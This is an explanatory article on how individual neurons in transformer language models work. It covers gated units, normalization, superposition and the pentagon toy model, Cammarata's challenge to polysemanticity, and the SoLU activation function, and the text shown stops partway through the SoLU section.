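# Individual neurons in transformers: superposition, routing through the residual stream, and how far single neurons can be interpreted

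## What a neuron in a transformer reads, computes and writes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Much of that computation happens in neurons, units that each produce a single number at each point in the text. A small model has many thousands of neurons and a large one has millions. Some produce large numbers only on text that a person can describe in a few words. For others, no one has yet found a short description, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the neurons themselves or the methods used to study them. A neuron's arithmetic is simple, but much of the disagreement depends on the details of that arithmetic.

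### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. For each token in the text, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and changes layer by layer. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

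Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward network). Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, multiplies their residual vectors by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted total to the current token's stream. An MLP works on one token's vector at a time, with the same learned weights at every position. The neurons are in the MLPs, so a neuron can respond to an earlier word only if some attention head has brought information about that word into the current token's stream.

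After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The logit is the dot product of the final vector and a stored vector for that token, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

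This way of describing the architecture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They observed that every attention block and every MLP takes its input from the residual stream by a linear projection and puts its result back by addition. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is just a sum:

residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention blocks so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

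That made small models without MLPs quite tractable. But the same researchers reported limited success in finding neurons they could interpret in the MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### An ordinary neuron

A neuron has a read vector **r** and a write vector **w**, both as long as the residual stream and both fixed once training ends. For a token whose residual vector is **x**, it does two things:

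activation = f(**r** · **x**)

output = activation × **w**

The function f is a nonlinearity. The oldest common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GELU and Swish are smooth versions of it that let small negative values through; Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). "Reading" here means only taking a dot product, and "writing" means only adding to the residual stream.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, a ReLU neuron has **r** = (1, 0, 2) and **w** = (0, 0.5, 0), and the current token has **x** = (2, −1, 1).

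- The dot product is 1×2 + 0×(−1) + 2×1 = 4. ReLU leaves it alone, so the activation is 4.
- The neuron adds 4 × (0, 0.5, 0) = (0, 2, 0) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, 1).
- Suppose some vocabulary token has the unembedding vector (0, 2, 1). If nothing else intervenes, its logit rises from −1 to 3.

On another token, with **x** = (−1, 3, 0), the dot product is −1, the activation is 0, and the neuron adds nothing. A GELU neuron's activation would be about −0.16, so it would add a small vector in the opposite direction.

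The vector (4, 5, 0) also gives an activation of 4. The neuron reduces the whole stream to one number, so very different residual vectors can produce the same activation. Its output varies only in how much of **w** it adds.

An MLP consists of many of these units in parallel, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as the sum of each neuron's activation times its write vector. Neurons in the same layer read the same **x**, and none can take another's output as input.

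### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use a more complicated unit. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single read vector with two, a gate vector **g** and an in vector **v**, and multiplied their results. In the version known as SwiGLU:

activation = Swish(**g** · **x**) × (**v** · **x**)

output = activation × **w**

The extra vector adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (an error measure, lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that adopted SwiGLU, and describes the reasons for its advantage as still poorly understood.

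For anyone trying to interpret a neuron, the main change is in the signs. A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector or stay silent. A SwiGLU neuron can add it or subtract it, and it can arrive at either result in two ways:

| **g** · **x** | **v** · **x** | Swish(**g** · **x**) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

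Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate value usually means a weak activation, though the activation can still be strong if the in value is large enough. Negative activations are not rare. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination of gate and in signs occurred. They expected one neuron in the last layer to have mostly positive activations because its gate and in vectors were so similar, but 67.7% of the time its gate value was positive and its in value was negative, making the activation negative.

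The output side is the same as before. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*: the context sets the amount and sign of what the neuron writes, but the direction is always the same. In code and many papers, the in weights are called the "up projection", and the write vectors are the columns of the "down projection".

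### Normalization before every read

The formulas so far leave out one step. Modern transformers normalize the residual vector before each block reads it, usually with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(**x**) = (**x** − mean) / standard deviation, then a learned scale and shift for each entry

For **x** = (2, −1, 1), the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 1.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1.07, −1.34, 0.27), before the learned scale and shift. The vector (20, −10, 10) gives the same result, because normalization removes the overall size of the stream and passes only the proportions between its entries to the neuron. Llama 2 and many later models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean.

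Most steps in layer normalization don't complicate interpretation. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are fixed operations, so researchers can fold them into the weights that follow, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021. They can't do the same with division by the standard deviation, because the divisor changes from token to token and depends on everything in the residual stream.

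A component can therefore weaken a neuron's response without writing anything that the neuron reads. Under RMSNorm, the dot product of the three-dimensional neuron above on (2, −1, 1) is 4 / 1.41 = 2.83. If another component adds (0, −9, 0) to the stream, the dot product before normalization is still 4, because the neuron's second weight is zero. But the root mean square rises to 5.92, so the normalized dot product falls to 4 / 5.92 = 0.68.

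### Why neurons are special coordinates

A layer's activations form a vector with one entry per neuron. Any other basis for the same space would describe the vector equally well, so studying the individual entries needs a justification.

The usual answer is that the nonlinearity distinguishes the individual entries because it acts on each one separately. If a layer were purely linear, one could rotate its activations and apply the reverse rotation to the next matrix without changing the network's output, so the individual entries would be arbitrary. An entry-by-entry nonlinearity prevents this. For example, if two ReLU neurons have dot products (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. MLP activations therefore have a privileged basis, a coordinate system that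 the architecture itself picks out. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that meaningful properties line up with single neurons.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Every component reads and writes it through full matrices, so the stream and all those matrices could be rotated together without changing the model's output. In theory, its 500th coordinate is therefore no more likely to be meaningful than a random direction.

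Tim Dettmers had noticed that, in practice, a few coordinates of the residual stream in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the model stored information along random directions, the entries of a residual vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation.

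They then looked for the cause of the outliers. One candidate was LayerNorm, which treats coordinates slightly unequally, but a model with a normalization unaffected by rotation had outliers just as extreme. Another was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. To test this, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation at every read and write, so that the stream used different coordinates from the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers vanished from the stream but persisted in the coordinates that the layers computed in. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. The 2023 experiments made Adam the most likely cause but did not prove it. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, took up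 the question and concluded that Adam is the cause.

Even so, residual coordinates do not have the same status as neurons. A transformer works just as well without special coordinates in its residual stream, as the rotated model shows, but rotating an MLP's activations changes what the network computes.

### Features, and neurons with more than one

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word belonging to a person's name. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in activation space. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

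That definition needs the word "seem" because responses that look unrelated may share a function in the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, and adds that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept.

Anthropic (2023) concluded from polysemantic neurons that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better units. An SAE is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Part of the motivation was superposition, the leading theory of polysemanticity, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

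The case for abandoning neurons as a unit of analysis looks weaker than it did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original examples of polysemanticity.

### What routing means

A neuron in a standard transformer can affect neurons in later layers only through the residual stream, because they are not directly connected. Routing is the path its contribution takes to a later neuron. The contribution either stays in the stream unchanged until the later neuron reads it, or neurons and attention heads in between read it and write something new to the stream.

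Suppose the example neuron sits in layer 2 and has added (0, 2, 0) to the stream. A neuron in layer 20 with read vector (0, 1, 0) reads that 2 directly, rescaled by normalization, unless something has cancelled it. Another neuron in layer 20, with read vector (0, 0, 1), gives no weight to what the layer 2 neuron wrote, but the layer 2 neuron still influences it if a neuron in layer 10 reads the second coordinate and writes to the third. Switching off the layer 10 neuron would cut this indirect path and leave the direct path to the first layer 20 neuron intact. Both kinds of path can operate at once, and an attention head can also carry the information to another token's stream.

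A neuron's output can reach later layers directly because the residual stream is a sum. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that information persists once added unless another layer actively deletes it. The strength of the direct connection between any two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector with the later neuron's read vector. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, describes how models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

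However, many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. With four neurons per stream dimension in each MLP, a 50-layer model has about 100 neurons per dimension before its midpoint and about as many after it. Their write vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so a later neuron that reads one contribution will generally pick up traces of others. Some neurons also appear to write the negative of what they read, which would free space for later layers.

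## Superposition and other explanations of neurons with several meanings

Under the superposition hypothesis, a single neuron can respond to both cat faces and car fronts because its layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained very small networks that behave this way. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation.

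### Sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues) or belong to a clause about music. In a layer with one neuron for each such feature, nearly all of the neurons would be inactive nearly all of the time.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that can fit grows exponentially with n. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors of length 1, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

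Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose feature A is present with strength 5, feature B is absent, and their directions have a cosine of 0.016. A neuron that reads B's direction gets 5 × 0.016 = 0.08 instead of 0. A nonlinearity with a slightly negative bias (a constant added to the dot product) easily fixes this by turning 0.08 into 0. But if a hundred features like A are present at once, their errors typically add up to about 0.8, and a bias large enough to remove that would also remove B when B is present but weak. Each extra feature therefore lets the layer represent more but makes its readings noisier, and the amount of noise depends on how many features are present together.

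### The pentagon

The smallest model that Elhage and colleagues use to show this has five features and two dimensions. Its input **x** is a list of five numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the five numbers to two, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them back to five:

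h = W**x**

**x′** = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + b)

Training adjusts W and the bias b to make **x′** as close as possible to **x**, giving more weight to errors on more important features. Column i of W is the direction that stands for feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, so it measures how much feature j, when present, registers as feature i.

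When every feature was always present, the trained model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. If the directions have length 1, the bias is 0, and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then

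WᵀW**x** = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

**x′** = (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309)

ReLU sets the two large errors to zero because they are negative, and the two small ones remain. A bias of −0.309 would remove those too, but it would also lower the correct answer from 1 to 0.691.

Whether the extra features are worth having depends on the ReLU. The table gives the total squared error over the five inputs with exactly one feature present, at strength 1. All features are weighted equally, and there is no bias.

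| Arrangement | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Without the ReLU, the interference from each added feature outweighs the benefit of representing it, and Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear model never represents more features than it has dimensions. Adding the ReLU makes the benefit greater than the interference.

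All of this assumes that features appear one at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, the output is (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0), so the largest value is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, h is zero, and the model cannot distinguish this input from one with no features present. Two neighbouring features cause much less error. For example, features 1 and 2 together give (1.309, 1.309, 0, 0, 0).

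Sparsity makes the bad cases, in which two or more features occur together, rare. Among inputs that contain at least one of the five features, 84% contain two or more at 50% sparsity, 20% at 90% sparsity, and 2% at 99% sparsity. At high sparsity, the pentagon's mistakes therefore do little harm compared with the right-angled arrangement, which always loses three features.

The way a network stores features can change abruptly as they become sparser. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from dropping one feature to storing both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute with features in superposition, using the absolute value function as a test. They proposed that real networks noisily simulate much larger and sparser ones, but said it was very unclear how far their toy-model results would carry over to real networks.

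### Polysemantic neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can also occur in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

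A neuron can respond to several features because the features lie along directions that don't match the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. Feature A activates the neurons at (2, 1) and feature B at (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But a later layer can recover A exactly by doubling the first activation, subtracting the second and dividing by 3, which gives 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the two together. The layer has enough dimensions to represent both features without interference. The nonlinearity on each neuron makes this misalignment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

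Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, a possibility that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) called incidental polysemanticity. Before training, a neuron's weights are random, so it may respond slightly to two unrelated features. If training strengthens the neuron that already responds most to each feature, one neuron can end up representing both. Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 neurons, and the neuron that initially responds most to each feature is random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, so on average about five pairs will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons are not the strongest responder to any feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that polysemantic neurons are unsurprising in a network with no training at all.

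A neuron may also respond to a single thing that the observer has no word for. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as concepts that people understand. If a neuron in AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, detected an important chemical structure that chemists did not yet recognise, it would seem to respond to unrelated proteins.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in the pentagon example. Its two-dimensional middle vector h holds five features in superposition, but h has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense. The ReLU units that take h as input each respond mainly to one feature. A transformer could work the same way, with many features in superposition in the residual stream and neurons that each pick out one of them. Finding superposition in the stream is therefore not evidence that the neurons are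 polysemantic.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Much of the apparent support for superposition in real models came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers trained an SAE on a model's activations, found thousands of features that people could describe, and took these to be the features that the model had packed together. Heap and colleagues tested whether an SAE would also produce describable features from a model that had learned nothing.

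They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the residual stream of the trained model and of several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they replaced everything except the embeddings in this way, and a third was the model before any training. As a control, they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

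To score the SAEs, they sampled 100 features from each and had Llama 3.1 70B describe every feature from text on which it was active. Llama then used the descriptions to judge whether marks on tokens in a passage were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, and only the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear gap.

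Features from randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model was building more abstract features. The score did not reflect this difference, because a feature that is active on a single word, such as *table*, is easy to describe accurately.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Language is sparse, with most words absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that structure. Alternatively, random layers may make sparse structure more pronounced, or even create it. In both cases, an SAE can find many readable features that the model never learned to store. A good description score is therefore weak evidence for superposition, though the experiment does not show that trained models lack it.

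### What Cammarata makes of the car and the dogs

The idea that networks represent unrelated things in the same neurons came from image models. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

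Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and he calls the circuit ordinary generalization and composition. The circuit was the only example the article gave and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Cammarata's team reached this view by using AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The team found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both dogs and cars seen head-on. The car signal passes through these neurons to the circuits for cars and for dogs in later layers.

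The original misreading came from how researchers had worked out what a neuron detects, which was to have an algorithm generate the image that activates it most. The training images contained far more dogs than cars, so the algorithm tended to produce pictures of dogs. The cat-and-car neuron gets a similar explanation. According to Leiphone, it detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes push its activation in the negative direction.

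These reinterpretations can be tested because they make different predictions from the original ones. For example, a neuron should respond to a fireboat's spray if it detects V shapes, but not if it detects cats and cars. Still, the reinterpretations concern only two examples in one image model from 2014. Correcting those examples removes the best-known evidence for superposition in neurons but provides little evidence about how often it occurs elsewhere.

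### The retrained network

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, which made that layer a bigger problem than either example. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easy to interpret.

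If a shortage of neurons had caused individual neurons to take on several meanings, the same number of neurons should have produced that result again. This is a serious difficulty for superposition as an account of this network. The argument is incomplete, however, because the percentage of readable neurons rests on judgments about each neuron individually, and a readable neuron can still help represent something else through small activations spread over many neurons.

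Cammarata then trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer called 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, whereas superposition would predict that each would represent several unrelated features. One of the ten, for curves and loops, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

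The toy models could not have produced this outcome. Their features are independent random numbers, so no coarser concept could cover several of them at once. Real features fall into related groups. A network with too few neurons to give each angle of curve its own can have one neuron for curves in general, and the pentagon result doesn't show whether training will lead to that or to packing the separate angles into superposition.

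### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in good networks still respond to odd collections of things. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization: a neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. In his example from a language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image model, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers came to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

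Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere. The grouping is nearly arbitrary, and a researcher has to separate the features before studying them. In recursive generalization, each new meaning develops from the previous one, so the combination of meanings is evidence of what the network learned. Cammarata says he has found this pattern everywhere he has looked. When he retrained Inception v1 with its original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find, they had come to respond to features related to their earlier ones.

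The weak point is the word "adjacent", because enough small steps can connect almost any two things, even broccoli and a dog. A chain that someone constructs after seeing both ends therefore proves little. It is much better evidence to observe the steps in order, across copies of the network saved at successive stages of training, and Cammarata says he now has evidence of this kind.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

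The central evidence for language models is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also have minor, closely related uses. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Studies from 2023 had rated almost no language-model neurons interpretable.

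*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen3 uses gated neurons, which can add or subtract their write vector, so each has a positive and a negative pole. The Inception neuron above would have V shapes at one pole and round shapes at the other.

Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share that have only one job. A neuron that detects legal language when its activation is positive and football when it is negative has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

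The larger uncertainty is how weak an activation can be and still count when listing a neuron's meanings. Cammarata says that weak activations make a big difference. A neuron for the Titanic responds most strongly to the ship and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Someone who examines only strong activations will record one meaning for each neuron, but may record several related ones after examining weaker activations too.

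The choice of scale also matters. Imagine a pole that is active on 1,000 tokens, with a highest activation of 10. Fifty activations are above 5, and all of them concern the Titanic. The other 950 are mostly below 2 and concern steamships in general. An auditor who looks only at activations above half the maximum will find a single meaning, while one who samples evenly by percentile will draw 95% of the examples from the weak group. Cammarata opposes imposing one standard on all neurons, which allows for differences between them but makes the total harder for others to reproduce.

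There is also no agreed definition of a single meaning. The same idiom in two languages could count as one or two. Errors in the tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at preceding text. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He asks readers to treat any such number as a rough guide, and considers why things share a neuron more important than the count.

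That last point is fair, so the 90% does not settle the issue. Superposition is a claim about unrelated features, and the 7% with two related jobs therefore don't support it. A high share of single-job poles doesn't rule it out either, if the weak activations below the threshold carry other features.

### Replies, and what remains of the case for superposition

The first replies were mostly about how much the essay had established. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks it uses the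 word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because Hilton's figure is the share of a model's computation that researchers can explain, and Cammarata's is the share of its parts that have a short description. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

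inneratom-ai put numbers on one side of that problem. They measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise that Goodfire's companion study had reported for one model. Across 23 open models, the share of neurons needed fell with size within each family of standard models, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. This is not evidence for superposition, since all 286,000 could have one job each. But it shows how much work would remain if they did. The same group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% directly.

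The result may also apply only to the kind of text that auditors use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that the field set out to explain and predict unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A pole with one function on ordinary text could have another on text that no audit included.

Superposition still has considerable support. The geometry is sound, and trained networks use it when their features are sparse and unrelated. The residual stream almost certainly needs superposition, whether or not neurons do. In Pythia models, probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) have found concepts that a few polysemantic neurons identify together. Models with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons readable, gained readable neurons, but other features seemed to become harder to find,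 as one would expect if the features had outnumbered the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, still counts superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the pentagon, each coordinate of h contributes to all five outputs whenever it is nonzero, and the other coordinate has to cancel the unwanted part. If language-model neurons worked this way, they should often contribute unrelated concepts together.

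### An observation that would separate the two accounts

Retraining a model from a different random start would help show whether features share neurons arbitrarily or by recursive generalization. If the sharing is arbitrary, "iy" should share a neuron with different features in the second model, and if it comes from recursive generalization, "iy" should tend to share one with "diy" and "do it yourself" again. Whoever judges whether the features are related would have to work blind, with real pairs from the same neuron mixed among random pairs, because people are good at finding connections. Arbitrary combinations would not establish superposition, though, since incidental polysemanticity predicts them too.

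Only superposition requires a later component that reads the combination of neurons, which Cammarata could not find in the car circuit. To show superposition, researchers would need to find a feature spread over several neurons that mainly represent unrelated features, and a later neuron or attention head whose weights add up the spread feature while the unrelated ones cancel. Ablating the spread feature's share of those activations should then remove its effect on the later component and leave the unrelated features intact. If researchers searched language models systematically and found many such circuits, superposition would account for some of the mixing, however interpretable each neuron looked by itself. If they found almost none, using methods that reliably find circuits planted in toy models, there would be little reason to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition.

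## SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons readable

In June 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic changed the transformer architecture to make MLP neurons easier to interpret. They had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any language model, and they thought superposition was the most likely reason. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) replaced the usual activation function, GELU, with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which discourages a model from spreading a feature over many neurons. In all but the largest model tested, the share of neurons that a person could quickly describe rose from about 35% to about 60%, and the models predicted text as well as before. But preserving performance required an extra step, which also made it possible for the models to keep spreading features over many neurons.

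### How large activations suppress small ones

GELU treats each neuron separately. It is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a smooth switch that rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In this formula, x is the list of dot products for all the neurons in a layer (not the residual vector), and the multiplication is entry by entry. For neuron i in a layer of n neurons, that means

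SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The softmax values add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron keeps most of its dot product only if that dot product is well above all the others. The table shows this for a layer of four neurons.

| Dot products | Softmax | After SoLU | After GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) |
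| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) |

For (4, 0, 0, 0), exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, so the strong neuron's share of the total is 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95%, and it keeps that fraction of its value. For (4, 1, 4, 1), the strong neurons each keep about 48% of their value, and the weak ones fall almost to zero. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the neurons are equal, and each keeps only a quarter of its value.

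The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, 4. SoLU shortens the first to 3.79 and the second to 1. A feature with a neuron of its own therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over a thousand neurons would lose 99.9% of its strength. This creates an incentive during training to align features with neurons. Barez and colleagues compare the effect to lateral inhibition in the brain, where an active nerve cell suppresses its neighbours.

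SoLU also has a drawback unrelated to polysemanticity. Even if each of the two strong neurons in (4, 1, 4, 1) represents exactly one feature, each loses half its value because the other is active. If ten neurons were equally strong, each would keep a tenth of its value.

### The performance cost and the extra LayerNorm

In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models got worse. They performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by applying an extra LayerNorm to the activations after SoLU, so that the MLP's output weights read

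f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

The researchers added the extra LayerNorm because they thought SoLU might be leaving the activations at an awkward scale for training. Performance recovered, and most of their experiments use this version. When they interpreted a neuron, however, they looked at its activation before the LayerNorm.

They later thought that the LayerNorm helps partly by undoing what SoLU does. For example, suppose a feature raises two neurons and lowers two others, giving the dot products (1, −1, 1, −1).

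- The softmax values are about 0.44 for the neurons at 1 and 0.06 for those at −1.
- SoLU returns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so the feature has lost most of its strength.
- The mean of these four numbers is 0.19, and their standard deviation is 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1, 1, −1).

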